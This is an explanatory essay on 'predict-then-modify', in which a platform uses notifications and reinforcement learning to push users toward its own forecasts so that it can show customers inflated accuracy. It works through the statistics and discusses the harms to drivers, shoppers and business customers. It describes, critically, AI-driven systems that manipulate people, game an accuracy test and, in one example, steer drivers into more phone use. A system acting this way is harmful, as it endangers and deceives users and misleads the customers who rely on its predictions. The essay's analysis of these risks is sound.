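# When platforms push users toward predicted behaviour: conflicts with business customers and harm to users

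## What do platforms predict, for whom, and about whom?

Companies such as Google and Facebook keep detailed records of what people do on their services. They use those records to forecast what people will do next, such as whether they will buy something, click an ad, abandon an app, vote, or have a baby. The companies keep some of these forecasts to themselves and sell others to outside businesses, either directly or through services that depend on them, such as targeted advertising. The platforms also decide what appears on people's screens and when, so they can influence the behaviour they are forecasting. A company can therefore make its forecasts more accurate either by predicting better or by moving people toward what it predicted.

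The platform is the company that runs the service. Its customers are the businesses and public bodies that buy its predictions, among them advertisers, insurers, governments, security forces and political consultants. Its users are the people whose behaviour it predicts. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) uses "customer" and "user" only in these senses. When a shop relies on Google's forecasts, the shop is the customer, and the person buying a lawnmower there is a user.

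A user mostly wants the service itself, such as a lift across town or news of friends, and has no part in the sale of the forecast. A customer wants to make better decisions, such as whom to show an ad or what premium to charge a driver. The platform wants revenue. More accurate forecasts are worth more to customers, who may also compare platforms, so the platform has a strong reason to make its forecasts accurate, or at least to make them look accurate.

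### Two prediction products

The term "prediction product" comes from the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff. It covers both forecasts that platforms sell and services that rely on forecasts.

Businesses use Google Analytics to measure what visitors do on their websites and apps. Once a day, Google also makes several predictions about each active user. Google's help page *Predictive metrics* defines purchase probability as the chance that a user active in the last 28 days will make a purchase within the next 7, and churn probability as the chance that a user active in the last 7 days will not be active in the next 7. Google also estimates the revenue each user will bring over 28 days. To train the models, it needs at least 1,000 returning users who bought (or left) and at least 1,000 who did not, over a seven-day period in the last 28 days. Google judges the quality of the models itself and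 stops updating the predictions when quality falls below its minimum.

When Google launched the two probabilities, it suggested how businesses might use them. A home improvement store could group everyone likely to buy within a week into an audience and send them a personalised message through Google Ads. An online publisher could identify readers likely to stop visiting and advertise a popular article to them. The store would want the predicted outcome to happen, whereas the publisher would be advertising to prevent it.

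Facebook's "loyalty prediction" also aimed to identify customers about to leave, but on a far larger scale. The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* made it public in April 2018, based on a confidential company document. In the document, Facebook offered to search its more than 2 billion users for millions who were "at risk" of switching from one brand to a competitor. An advertiser could then aim ads at those people before they had made up their minds. Facebook called the benefit "improved marketing efficiency". The inputs included location, device and Wi-Fi details, video viewing and friendships, including how similar a person was to their friends. Facebook described the data as aggregated and anonymised, and advertisers would be able to reach the group but would not get a list of names.

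The report linked the service to FBLearner Flow, a machine-learning system that Facebook had presented in 2016 as a way to tailor its site to each user's preferences. Facebook denied that it used FBLearner Flow for marketing, calling this a "mischaracterization", and said it had been open about using machine learning for ads. It did not answer repeated questions about which data went into the predictions, or whether it might use them in political campaigns or health care. In its reported reply, Facebook did not dispute that the document was genuine. The Intercept did not report how accurate the predictions were or how many advertisers bought them.

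Frank Pasquale, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, told The Intercept that the service reminded him of a "protection racket", in which Facebook watches for a rival trying to win over a company's buyers and then steps in to keep them. He also worried, as later writers did, that Facebook might turn its predictions into "self-fulfilling prophecies", because "once they've made this prediction, they have a financial interest in making it true". The reporter explained that once Facebook has told an advertiser that somebody will do a certain thing next month, it must either see that happen or show that it helped to prevent it, and it is unclear how it could show the latter. Shmueli and Tafti later quoted the reporter's explanation as Pasquale's own words.

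Pasquale's worry that Facebook has an incentive to make its predictions come true fits some products better than others. An advertiser that buys loyalty predictions wants to keep its buyers, and Facebook earns money from the ads meant to keep them. If a buyer who was predicted to leave stays, the advertiser may therefore see the wrong prediction as a success. The incentive is strongest where business customers judge the platform by how many of its predictions come true. Neither Pasquale nor The Intercept reported an instance of Facebook acting on this incentive.

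### How far off a prediction is

Statisticians measure a forecast's accuracy by its prediction error, the actual outcome minus the predicted one. A platform might predict, for example, how often three people will open a shopping app next week.

| Person | Predicted | Actual | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 8 | 4 | −4 | 16 |

Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The average of the last column, called the mean squared error, is 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7, and nearly all of it comes from the error for Cleo. The same calculation works for probabilities, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. If a platform predicts a 0.8 chance that a shopper will buy, the squared error is 0.04 if the shopper buys and 0.64 if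 not.

Data scientists normally lower this number by improving their predictions, with better models or more data, and treat what people did as fixed. But a platform can also influence what people do. If a few well-timed notifications had brought Cleo back to the app three more times, the average would have dropped to about 0.7 without any change to the forecasts.

### Ways of changing what users do

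Behaviour modification is any deliberate change to what users see or experience that is meant to alter what they do. Writers often fail to distinguish between several narrower terms, some for types of behaviour modification and others for related ideas.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour in a predictable direction, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, a canteen nudges its diners when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf.

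Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find which actions work. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward if the result is the one its designers chose, and learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. A reminder app, for example, might send notifications at different hours and settle on the hour when a particular person usually taps them. Shmueli and Tafti cite published work in which Facebook used the method on push notifications and LinkedIn used a simpler related method to place ads.

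A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make, by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product is almost sold out. The European Commission proposed the plan on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour.

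Persuasive design aims to change behaviour or form a habit, by honest or deceptive means. For example, a fitness wristband might congratulate its wearer on walking 10,000 steps. Engagement optimisation means choosing content or features to maximise clicks, time spent or return visits, as when a video site queues the clip most likely to keep a viewer watching.

Dark patterns, persuasive design and engagement optimisation overlap because each term describes a different aspect of a design. "Dark pattern" refers to the method, "persuasive" to the purpose, and "engagement" to the quantity the platform is trying to raise. A notification can fit all three terms if it falsely says that friends are waiting, is meant to build a habit of checking, and is sent because it brings people back. But a hidden cancellation button is a dark pattern that doesn't increase engagement, and an app that helps people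 quit smoking can be persuasive without deceiving them or taking up much of their time.

Infinite scroll, a feed with no end, is a harder case because it can build a habit and lengthen visits without false statements. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, could push users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The usual EU term for such features is "addictive design", which the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) treats as a separate subject from dark patterns. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, describes it in *Addictive online design* (2026) as design aimed at "captivating attention and maximising user engagement".

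ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement, and that books and television might also be addictive under its definition. This is a fair complaint about the word "addictive", but it doesn't refute the narrower point that companies can design such features to change how long people stay and how often they return.

### Where the idea came from

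Pasquale made his remark in 2018. The next year three books took up the same theme, each from a different angle.

Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) described a trade in predictions of human behaviour, which she called "behavioural futures markets". She counts Google's click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it, as the first globally successful prediction product. In The Intercept's interview *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice* (2019), Zuboff recalled wondering how Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chair, could say publicly in 2012 that Google did not sell its users' data. She explained that the data are only the raw material, and that businesses pay for predictions made from them. As competition between these products grew, she argued, companies discovered that the most predictive data come from intervening in what people do. Writing for Nesta,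 a British innovation foundation, she called this phase "economies of action". In her account, the intervention serves business customers at users' expense, because platforms steer people toward outcomes they want to guarantee to the businesses that pay them.

Social media algorithms typically aim to maximise clicks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that they can do this more effectively by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing people what they already like. Predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on, and Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In this account, predictability is a means to more clicks, and the platform does not need to impress customers with its forecasts. In an interview for the World Economic Forum, Russell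 said the available evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves. He also said he thought the polarisation was an unintended by-product.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff argued in 2019 that the more closely users conform to what a platform's algorithms predict, the more the platform can brag to buyers about its accuracy and its power to change what people do.

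Galit Shmueli, of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, and Ali Tafti, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, put these remarks into statistical terms in a 2020 preprint, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in 2023. They asked what happens to prediction error when a platform issues a forecast and then pushes behaviour toward it. Ordinary forecasting notation cannot express this push, so they borrowed the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which shows that someone has deliberately changed a variable rather than only observed it. Unlike Zuboff, they conclude that the customer can lose as well as the user. An insurer that buys risk scores wants to avoid dangerous drivers, so it gains nothing if a platform makes drivers more dangerous to prove the scores right.

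Shmueli and Tafti do not document a platform pushing users toward predicted behaviour. They write that their goal "is not to offer new evidence", and they label their main example, in which a platform sells drivers' risk scores to an insurer, as fictitious. In their closing pages they call the strategy "likely to occur", a judgement they base on the incentives and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

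## How can a platform make its own predictions come true?

In Shmueli and Tafti's invented example, a ride-sharing or social media platform offers an insurer scores that describe how riskily its users drive. The insurer plans to buy scores on an ongoing basis, so it first asks for a demonstration of their accuracy, either to compare several platforms or to decide whether the scores are accurate enough for its purposes. The check comes a week after the forecasts, and the platform can influence the drivers during that week.

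### Train, predict, modify, evaluate

The two companies need a risk they can measure, so they choose how much each driver uses the platform's app while driving. They assume that heavier use means more risk, and they agree to forecast each driver's use seven days ahead. At first the platform only forecasts this use, either with a model it has already trained on its own data or with one it quickly retrains on the drivers who matter to the insurer, such as those in one region.

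Next the platform picks a group of drivers, the showcase sample, and predicts how much each of them will use the app at the wheel in a week's time. It can give these predictions to the insurer immediately, which makes the demonstration look rigorous because the platform can't quietly edit them after seeing what the drivers did. However, the platform can still influence how the drivers behave.

The modify step takes up the rest of the week. The platform decides how many notifications each driver gets, what they are about and how they arrive, and Shmueli and Tafti assume that it can raise or lower app use in this way. Suppose it has predicted 30 minutes of app use a day for two drivers, but one is averaging 24 minutes and the other 38. The platform sends the first driver more notifications, or more tempting ones, and holds some back from the second. *Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*,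 an article on the training site Statistics.com, describes an earlier version of the example in which an app offered low-risk and moderate-risk drivers ways to limit calls and notifications, and showed high-risk drivers advertisements for beer towards the end of the working day.

At the end of the week, the platform compares what the drivers did with its predictions and gives the insurer a summary, such as the mean squared error. If the insurer likes the result, it buys scores for other drivers. The platform may never have pushed those drivers, so its predictions may not be as accurate for them.

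The same procedure would work for other predictions if the platform has some influence over the outcome. A company that predicts when a delivery will arrive could pay its couriers to speed up or slow down. One that predicts how much a user will donate could show the user gifts of about that amount from friends. The procedure becomes harder if the platform wants several predictions to look accurate at once, say for risk tomorrow and risk next week, because a push that makes one come true may make the other less accurate.

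### How software could learn the pushes

A platform's staff could not easily work out the right pushes by hand, because the best combination of message content, timing, device and pressure or praise differs from one user to the next. Companies often compare two versions of a feature by showing them to randomly chosen groups (A/B testing), but this becomes impractical with thousands of possible combinations. Shmueli and Tafti therefore see reinforcement learning as the natural tool for the modify step, because it learns by trial and error on the users themselves and can handle rewards that come only after several actions.

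To set up the program, engineers specify what it can observe, what it can do and what reward it receives. In the driver example, it might observe a driver's history, the fixed prediction, the app use so far and the number of days left. It could send a notification with a sound, send a silent one, or send nothing. The reward could be minus the squared gap between the driver's current average and the prediction. For the driver who averages 24 minutes against a prediction of 30, the reward is −36, which improves to −4 if further notifications bring the average to 28. For the driver who averages 38, it is −64 until the program learns to lower the average by sending fewer notifications. The same reward leads the program to push some drivers' app use up and others' down, so it can encourage people to use their phones while driving without anyone writing a rule telling it to.

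LinkedIn already chooses notifications with a program of this general kind, though with a different reward. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The program uses information such as the user's recent notifications and the time since their last visit to choose whether to send a push notification, add a badge to the app's icon, or do nothing. Its rewards are predicted clicks and actual visits, minus a penalty for sending too much. In a one-week test on 2% of users, a new version produced 0.72% more visits and sent 1.68% fewer notifications than the reinforcement learning system it was meant to replace. The engineers could also set a higher or lower target for clicks, and the actual click rate rose with the target.

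That is fairly fine control, but LinkedIn's program is rewarded for increasing clicks and visits, not for hitting a prediction. For predict-then-modify, engineers would have to give the program a separate target for each user and penalise it for overshooting as well as falling short.

Academic researchers have come closer to steering individual users toward a target. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a recommender system to lead a user toward an item the platform has chosen by first recommending other items the user is likely to accept. In their illustration, a science fiction fan sees *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, and finally a comedy, *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The training reward combines the chance that the user accepts each recommendation with the rise in the user's estimated interest in the target. On a standard set of film ratings, the target film climbed an average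 of 728 places in the user's estimated ranking, compared with 254 before the reinforcement learning stage of training.

The "users" in these experiments were other recommender models trained on past behaviour, so the result shows that the program can steer a simulated person, but not how far it would have steered real viewers. The target was also something the platform wanted to promote, whereas the modify step would require the platform to target whatever it had predicted the user would do.

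Reinforcement learning can also fail in ways that would matter in a one-week demonstration. When Hou and colleagues used a standard training method, the program soon gave everyone nearly the same list of recommendations. It also made the list as long as the rules allowed, because each extra item added a little to the reward on average. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that the methods are brittle, need a lot of data, and can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of it. A showcase sample offers little data, whereas LinkedIn collected a week of partly randomised decisions on 2% of its users, millions of people, before it trained the new version.

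A platform could get around the shortage by first learning from its other users. Shmueli and Tafti mention this possibility but expect such training usually to serve another goal, such as engagement. Even so, a program that has learned which notifications make people open an app has learned much of what the modify step requires. The platform would still need to change the reward and let the program adapt to each driver.

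### Attacks, gaming and uplift modelling

Computer security researchers study adversarial attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data, the model itself or its output. For example, an attacker might insert false trips into the platform's records so that a careful driver gets a bad score. This changes the prediction without changing how the person drives. In predict-then-modify, the company that made the prediction changes how the person drives to match its prediction.

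Users can interfere with predictions too. A driver could lock the phone in the glovebox while the platform is collecting data and take it out again once the score is set. This is known as gaming, and insurers' own apps can make it possible. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, ran a randomised trial with 2,020 customers of Progressive, a large American car insurer, whose app recorded how much they handled their phones at the wheel. Participants could relabel a trip to say that they had been passengers. Those offered money for low phone use could gain by relabelling trips on which they had used the phone, so the researchers repeated their analysis with the app's original labels. The main results held. Drivers who game a score want it to be favourable even if it is inaccurate, whereas a platform that follows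 Shmueli and Tafti's procedure wants an accurate score regardless of whether it favours the driver.

Uplift modelling resembles predict-then-modify more closely because it also combines prediction with attempts to change behaviour. An analyst estimates how much an action would change different people's behaviour, then directs it at those who would respond best. The Progressive trial illustrates the information this requires. One combination of weekly messages and payments reduced phone use by 157 seconds per hour of driving among people whose earlier use was above the median but outside the top quarter. The researchers found no reduction among the heaviest users. The analysis was exploratory, but if the pattern held up, an insurer that wanted to spend its money well would make the offer to the moderately heavy users.

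Shmueli and Tafti point out that uplift modelling and predict-then-modify differ in the order of events. In uplift modelling, analysts see how people respond to an action and base their predictions on those responses, whereas in predict-then-modify the platform makes its prediction before it acts. The purposes also differ, since the insurer in the uplift example would want less phone use, while the platform wants whatever amount it has predicted. But the two approaches could share tools. A platform with good estimates of how each driver responds to notifications would know which notifications to send to reach a given amount of phone use.

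Forecasters more often worry about unplanned changes. Their methods assume that people will keep behaving much as they did in the training data, and a recession or a new competitor can break that assumption, usually making predictions worse. A platform that pushes its users also changes conditions between training and use, but it chooses the change that makes its predictions look better.

### What the prediction error consists of

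Pushing can reduce some parts of the prediction error and not others, so it helps to take the error apart. Statisticians do this with a standard formula, which applies to users who have the same recorded features, such as drivers of the same age who cover the same distance each day:

error = noise variance + bias² + model variance

Noise variance measures how widely these users' behaviour varies around its true mean. It comes from everything that the platform's data don't capture, such as a sick child or a quarrel at work, so no model can remove it.

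Bias is the true mean minus the average prediction, where the average covers all the models the platform might have obtained by training on different samples of the same size. Bias is therefore negative when predictions are too high on average. (Many textbooks subtract in the opposite order.) More data will not remove bias, because it arises when the model has the wrong shape, for instance when it fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

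Model variance is how much the prediction would change if the platform trained on a different sample. It shrinks as the sample grows.

The formula follows from splitting the gap between behaviour and prediction into three pieces. If y is what a driver does, f the true mean, g the prediction and m the average prediction, then

y − g = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − g)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the three pieces plus products of different pieces. These products average to zero because the noise is zero on average and has no connection with the training sample, and because g equals m on average. The averages of the three squares are the noise variance, the squared bias and the model variance.

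Shmueli and Tafti then account for the push. In ordinary forecasting, the true mean is E[y | x], the average behaviour y of people with recorded features x. After a push, it is E[y | do(B), x], where B is what the platform does. The "do" applies to B rather than y because the platform cannot set a driver's behaviour directly. It can only send or withhold notifications, which influence the driver's behaviour by affecting what the driver thinks or feels.

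The difference between these two means is the average push, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect. If its size is p, the true mean moves from f to f + p, and the middle piece of the gap grows from f − m to f + p − m, which is p plus the bias. The noise may change too. The prediction was fixed before the push began, so the formula leaves model variance as it was:

error with pushing = new noise variance + (average push + bias)² + model variance

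### When a push lowers the error

Subtracting the ordinary error from the error with pushing gives the change that the push brings about:

change = (new noise variance − old noise variance) + p² + 2 × p × bias

If the noise stays the same, the change equals p × (p + 2 × bias). The push reduces the error only when this change is negative, which happens when p lies between zero and minus twice the bias. A push in the wrong direction, or one more than twice the size of the bias, increases the error. The best average push is minus the bias, because it brings the squared term to zero, its lowest possible value.

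Suppose a model's average prediction is 30 minutes of phone use a day for drivers whose true mean is 20. The bias is −10. With a noise variance of 64 and a model variance of 4, the error is 64 + (−10)² + 4 = 168. The table shows what different pushes would do, first those that leave the noise unchanged and then those that also cut its variance to 25.

| Average push (minutes a day) | Average phone use | Error if noise variance stays at 64 | Error if noise variance falls to 25 |
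|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15 | 293 | 254 |
| 0 | 20 | 168 | 129 |
| +5 | 25 | 93 | 54 |
| +10 | 30 | 68 | 29 |
| +15 | 35 | 93 | 54 |
| +20 | 40 | 168 | 129 |
| +25 | 45 | 293 | 254 |

A push of +10 with less noise reduces the error from 168 to 29. The typical miss, which is the square root of the error, falls from about 13 minutes to a little over 5. Moving the mean accounts for 100 of the 139-point reduction, and the drop in noise accounts for the other 39. The model is no better than before, since it still predicts 30 minutes for drivers who would use their phones for 20 if left alone, and those drivers now use their phones for ten minutes more each day.

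Less noise also gives the platform more room for mistakes. In this example, once the noise variance falls to 25, any average push between about −2 and +22 minutes is better than leaving the drivers alone. But clumsy pushes can make behaviour more erratic. Users may not see what the platform intended, because friends' posts, the day's news and when they open the app also affect what they see. If pushing raised the noise variance above 164, no average push could make up for it.

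The example uses round numbers, and real drivers handle their phones much less. In the Progressive trial, median phone handling was 216 seconds per hour of driving, and median driving time was 6.7 hours a week. A driver at both medians would handle the phone for about 24 minutes a week, compared with 20 minutes a day in the example.

The trial also suggests that notifications have limited effect on this habit. Delgado and colleagues sent some participants weekly messages that compared their phone use with that of similar drivers. The messages alone had no statistically significant effect. Combined with payments of up to $50 or $100 over seven weeks, they cut phone use by 15% to 21%, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference after the programme ended. The worked example requires a larger change, a rise of 50%.

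Raising phone use may be easier than lowering it, since a notification gives people a reason to pick up the phone, but the trial did not test this. A score based on app use would also miss some of the danger. *Fear of Missing Out Predicts Distraction by Social Reward Signals* cites laboratory research in which people did worse on demanding tasks when a notification arrived, even if they left the phone alone.

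### Good models, biased models and unstable ones

How much a platform gains from pushing depends on what is wrong with its model. Shmueli and Tafti consider three cases.

A deep learning model trained on a huge amount of data may have very little bias and almost no model variance, so nearly all of its error is noise. If it predicts 20 minutes for drivers who average 20, moving the average by 3 minutes adds 9 to the error. The platform can still lower the error by keeping each driver's time closer to 20. If it cuts the noise variance from 64 to 25 without moving the average, the error also falls from 64 to 25. A push that moves the average lowers the error here only if the noise variance falls by more than the square of the push.

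Simpler methods, such as linear regression or small decision trees, can remain badly biased even with unlimited data. Shmueli and Tafti give the example of a platform that predicts risk from the distance people drive each day, using a straight line when the true relationship is a curve. To make its predictions come true, the platform has to make drivers riskier where the line runs above the curve and safer where it runs below. The push must be as large as the bias, so a platform that intends to push users still benefits from improving its model, because better predictions leave it with less behaviour to change.

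A model trained on few examples may be right on average over many possible samples but far off with the one sample the platform has. Shmueli and Tafti expect pushing to achieve little in this case. If the model variance in the earlier example were 400 instead of 4, the error would start at 564, and the ideal average push with less noise would reduce it only to 425. They add that unstable predictions would lead to erratic pushes, and that a reinforcement learning program would take longer to learn these pushes.

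The formula probably makes this case look worse for the platform than it is. In deriving it, Shmueli and Tafti treat the pushed mean as if it were the same whichever sample the platform trained on. But in their own procedure the platform pushes each driver toward the prediction it has issued, and that prediction depends on the sample. If the push closes a share s of the gap between a driver's true mean and the issued prediction, a share 1 − s of the gap is left, and the error becomes

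new noise variance + (1 − s)² × (bias² + model variance)

A push that closes the whole gap therefore removes the model variance along with the bias. The error would drop to 25 instead of 29 in the main example, and to 25 instead of 425 in the unstable one. This fits Shmueli and Tafti's remark, later in the paper, that pushing can hide poor performance caused by high variance as well as high bias.

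However, doing this with an unstable model would take very large pushes. In the example with a model variance of 400, the typical gap between the true mean and the issued prediction is about 22 minutes, for drivers who average 20. Some would have to give up their phones almost entirely, and others would have to double their use. So the problem with a poor model is practical, because the platform may be unable to move people far enough.

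### Why pushed users become more alike

Shmueli and Tafti argue that pushing users toward their predicted behaviour can make them behave more alike as well as more predictably, because people with the same recorded features receive the same prediction even if they differ in ways the platform has not recorded.

Suppose two drivers, Dana and Eli, have records that look identical, and the platform predicts that each will use the phone for 30 minutes a day. Without a push, Dana would use it for 12 minutes and Eli for 28, an average of 20. If the platform pushes each of them up by 5 minutes, they reach 17 and 33. They still differ by 16 minutes, and the average squared error falls from 164 to 89. If the platform instead closes half the gap between each driver's natural use and the prediction, Dana goes up by 9 minutes to 21 and Eli by 1 minute to 29. The average push is still 5 minutes, but the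 two drivers now differ by only 8 minutes and the average squared error is 41.

The extra improvement comes entirely from reducing the noise variance from 64 to 16. The platform has to adjust its notifications to each person's behaviour during the week to achieve this. This is why Shmueli and Tafti think platforms may find personalised pushes worth investing in, and why a program that tracks each driver's running average would do better than a single campaign aimed at everyone.

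Pushing users toward predicted behaviour makes people who share a prediction more alike, but not necessarily the whole population. If a model exaggerates the difference between long-distance and short-distance drivers, pushing will move the two groups further apart while making the members of each group more alike. If the model is accurate, the whole population also becomes more uniform, because predictions are averages and vary less than the behaviour they summarise.

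The effect is easiest to see when the outcome is yes or no. Shmueli and Tafti derive their formula only for quantities such as minutes, but they note that with two possible outcomes the platform would push people toward the one it considers more likely. Suppose it gives each of 100 shoppers a 0.8 chance of buying, and 80 of them would buy without being pushed. The predicted rate is exactly right, and the average squared error is 0.16. If the platform then persuades the other 20 to buy, the error falls to 0.04, even though a prediction of 0.8 is now too low for everyone.

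## When does this work against the customer, and which users does it harm?

Whether pushing users toward predicted behaviour helps or hurts a business customer depends on what the customer wants to happen. Shmueli and Tafti's insurer wants fewer accidents, so a platform that causes them works against it. A shop wants more of its predicted purchases to happen, while a bakery chain deciding how much bread to bake only needs an accurate forecast. Timing also matters, because a push can help a customer while it lasts but cost it money once the platform stops.

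### Customers who want to prevent the outcome

In most of Shmueli and Tafti's examples, the customer fears the predicted outcome. The maker of a stress-reduction app buys predictions of mental health risk so it can help the people most likely to need it. A security or social services agency wants to know who may commit a crime, and a government wants to know who is likely to become severely ill with Covid-19. Like the driver example, these cases are hypothetical. In each, the platform could improve its demonstration by causing what the customer wants to prevent. For instance, it could nudge people with high risk scores toward crime, or encourage people it predicted would fall ill to visit crowded places.

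In this case, both the customer and its users are harmed, but the users are harmed more. The app maker paid for predictions that made its own work harder, while its users suffer the stress.

Successful prevention also makes good predictions look bad. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospitals that predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. If a high score prompts the hospital to arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well, the prediction was useful but did not come true. A customer that only counts how many predictions come true would record an error. Asking what would have happened without the follow-up care would be better, but that is much harder to find out. A platform judged by the count gets more credit for a patient who returns than for one who stays well.

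When a customer wants to prevent the predicted behaviour, pushing users toward it harms the customer but doesn't always harm the users. A brand that buys Facebook's loyalty predictions, for example, wants to keep the buyers who are about to leave. If the platform pushed those buyers toward a rival to prove its forecast right, the brand would lose sales, but the buyers might be no worse off, and some might even get a cheaper product.

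### Customers who want the outcome to happen

A shop that buys purchase predictions wants them to come true. If a platform pushes likely buyers to buy, its forecasts look more accurate and the shop sells more. Some users will be happy with what they bought, but the push may harm others who had a good reason to hesitate, such as an overdrawn bank account.

When steering users also benefits the business customer, the arrangement is close to the one Zuboff described, in which platforms steer people toward outcomes that businesses pay for. Users also have the least protection in this case. An insurer that discovers a platform has been making drivers more dangerous will complain, which helps the drivers, but a shop with rising sales and accurate forecasts has no reason to complain.

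A platform that cared only about accuracy would work against the shop by pushing unlikely buyers away from buying, and the shop would lose the few sales it might have made to them. Similarly, a political consultant would be pleased if a platform made sure that reliable supporters voted, but a campaign also wants its less reliable supporters to vote. The platform could make its forecasts about them come true by keeping them at home, and they would lose their say in the election. In practice, a platform that earns money from ads or commissions has a strong reason not to discourage purchases, so it would have to weigh accuracy against sales.

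### Customers who only want to know

The bakery chain doesn't mind whether people buy 9,000 loaves or 11,000, as long as it has baked the right number. While the platform keeps pushing shoppers toward its forecast, the chain gets what it paid for. But the platform is changing the shoppers' habits only to make its forecast correct.

The chain's trouble starts when the platform stops pushing users toward the predicted behaviour, which Shmueli and Tafti expect to happen soon after the sale. Even if the pushing had a lasting effect on the showcase sample, that effect would not extend to the new people whose behaviour the platform forecasts for the customer. The chain then throws bread away or runs out of it. Shmueli and Tafti argue that a customer would have to buy the pushing along with the predictions to get the accuracy it saw in the demonstration.

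They also consider a platform that keeps pushing everyone toward the predicted behaviour after the sale. The forecasts would then stay accurate, which they find "in itself alarming". Either the customer knows why the forecasts are so accurate and is complicit, or it doesn't know and the platform is deceiving it.

When business customers such as lenders and insurers use predictions to set prices, the prices can make those predictions come true, even if the company that supplied the predictions does nothing more. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments then cause the default. The borrower would have been better off with a lower risk score, and the bank may lose money on a loan that its model appears to have judged correctly.

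### Do high-risk predictions become high-risk realities?

Predict-then-modify endangers drivers whose predicted minutes of phone use are too high, because the platform pushes them to use their phones more. It can also make a high-risk driver safer, for example by pushing someone who would have spent 75 minutes on the phone toward a prediction of 60. Shmueli and Tafti write that it would harm drivers because "it would turn high-risk predictions into high-risk realities", which is only partly right for a quantity such as minutes of phone use.

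Yes-or-no outcomes work differently. Shmueli and Tafti leave the derivation for these to future research, but it is short if the customer judges accuracy by squared error. Suppose the platform gives a user a score of p, and after the push the true chance of the outcome is q. If the outcome happens, the squared error is (1 − p)², and if it doesn't, the squared error is p². Weighting each by its probability gives

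expected squared error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² + q(1 − 2p)

The platform fixed p before it began to push, so it can now change only q. When p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so the error falls as q rises, all the way to 1. When p is below one half, the error falls as q drops, all the way to 0. When p is exactly one half, changing q does not affect the error.

When predicting minutes of phone use, the platform would stop pushing the driver once they reached the predicted number, but when predicting a yes-or-no outcome, it gains by pushing past the predicted probability.

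The claim about high-risk realities therefore holds only for scores above one half, and many of the outcomes that customers fear are less likely than that. If an insurer's worst drivers have a one-in-five chance of an accident this year, the platform lowers its squared error by keeping all of them safe, which is also what the insurer and the drivers would want.

The results are more mixed when a few users have high scores and most have low ones. Suppose a platform scores 1,000 users for some bad outcome, giving a score of 0.7 to 50 of them and 0.05 to the other 950. Suppose also that the scores are correct for users the platform doesn't push, and that its pushes always work.

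| | 50 users with a score of 0.7 | 950 users with a score of 0.05 | All 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bad outcomes without pushing | 35 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| Bad outcomes with full pushing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average squared error without pushing | 0.21 | 0.0475 | 0.056 |
| Average squared error with full pushing | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |

The total number of bad outcomes falls by 39%, but 15 of the high scorers who would have escaped the bad outcome now suffer it. Because the total can improve while a small group is badly hurt, an investigator would have to look at high and low scorers separately.

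The platform could get most of the benefit without hurting anyone. About 88% of the reduction in error comes from making the low scorers safer. If the platform pushed only the low scorers, the average error would still fall from 0.056 to 0.013.

A less scrupulous platform would choose which users to push first according to what limits it. If it could reach only a few people, it would start with the high scorers, because pushing one all the way reduces the total error by 0.12, compared with 0.045 for a low scorer. However, it would have to raise a high scorer's chance by 30 percentage points, and lower a low scorer's by only 5. If the difficulty of a push grows in proportion to the size of the change, pushing low scorers reduces the error more than twice as much for the same effort.

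### Who pays in the 1,000-user example

If the bad outcome is an accident that costs the insurer $1,000, and the insurer charges each driver in line with the score, it collects $82,500 from the whole group. While the push lasts, it pays $50,000 for 50 accidents. It loses $15,000 on the high scorers, who pay $35,000 and cost $50,000, but makes $47,500 on the low scorers, who have no accidents. So even an insurer can profit from the push for a time, while 15 drivers have accidents they would otherwise have avoided.

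The demonstration harms the insurer later, if the insurer believes it. Having seen no accidents among 950 low scorers, the insurer might offer similar drivers almost free cover to win them from its competitors. Without the push, 950 such drivers would cost it $47,500. It might also refuse to insure anyone with a score of 0.7, since everyone with that score in the demonstration had an accident. Three in ten of the people it turned away would not have had an accident.

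For a shop, the same numbers give the opposite result. If the outcome is a purchase, full pushing reduces sales from 82.5 to 50. Sales fall as soon as the push begins, because most of them come from people who are individually unlikely to buy. The push would increase sales only among the 50 likely buyers.

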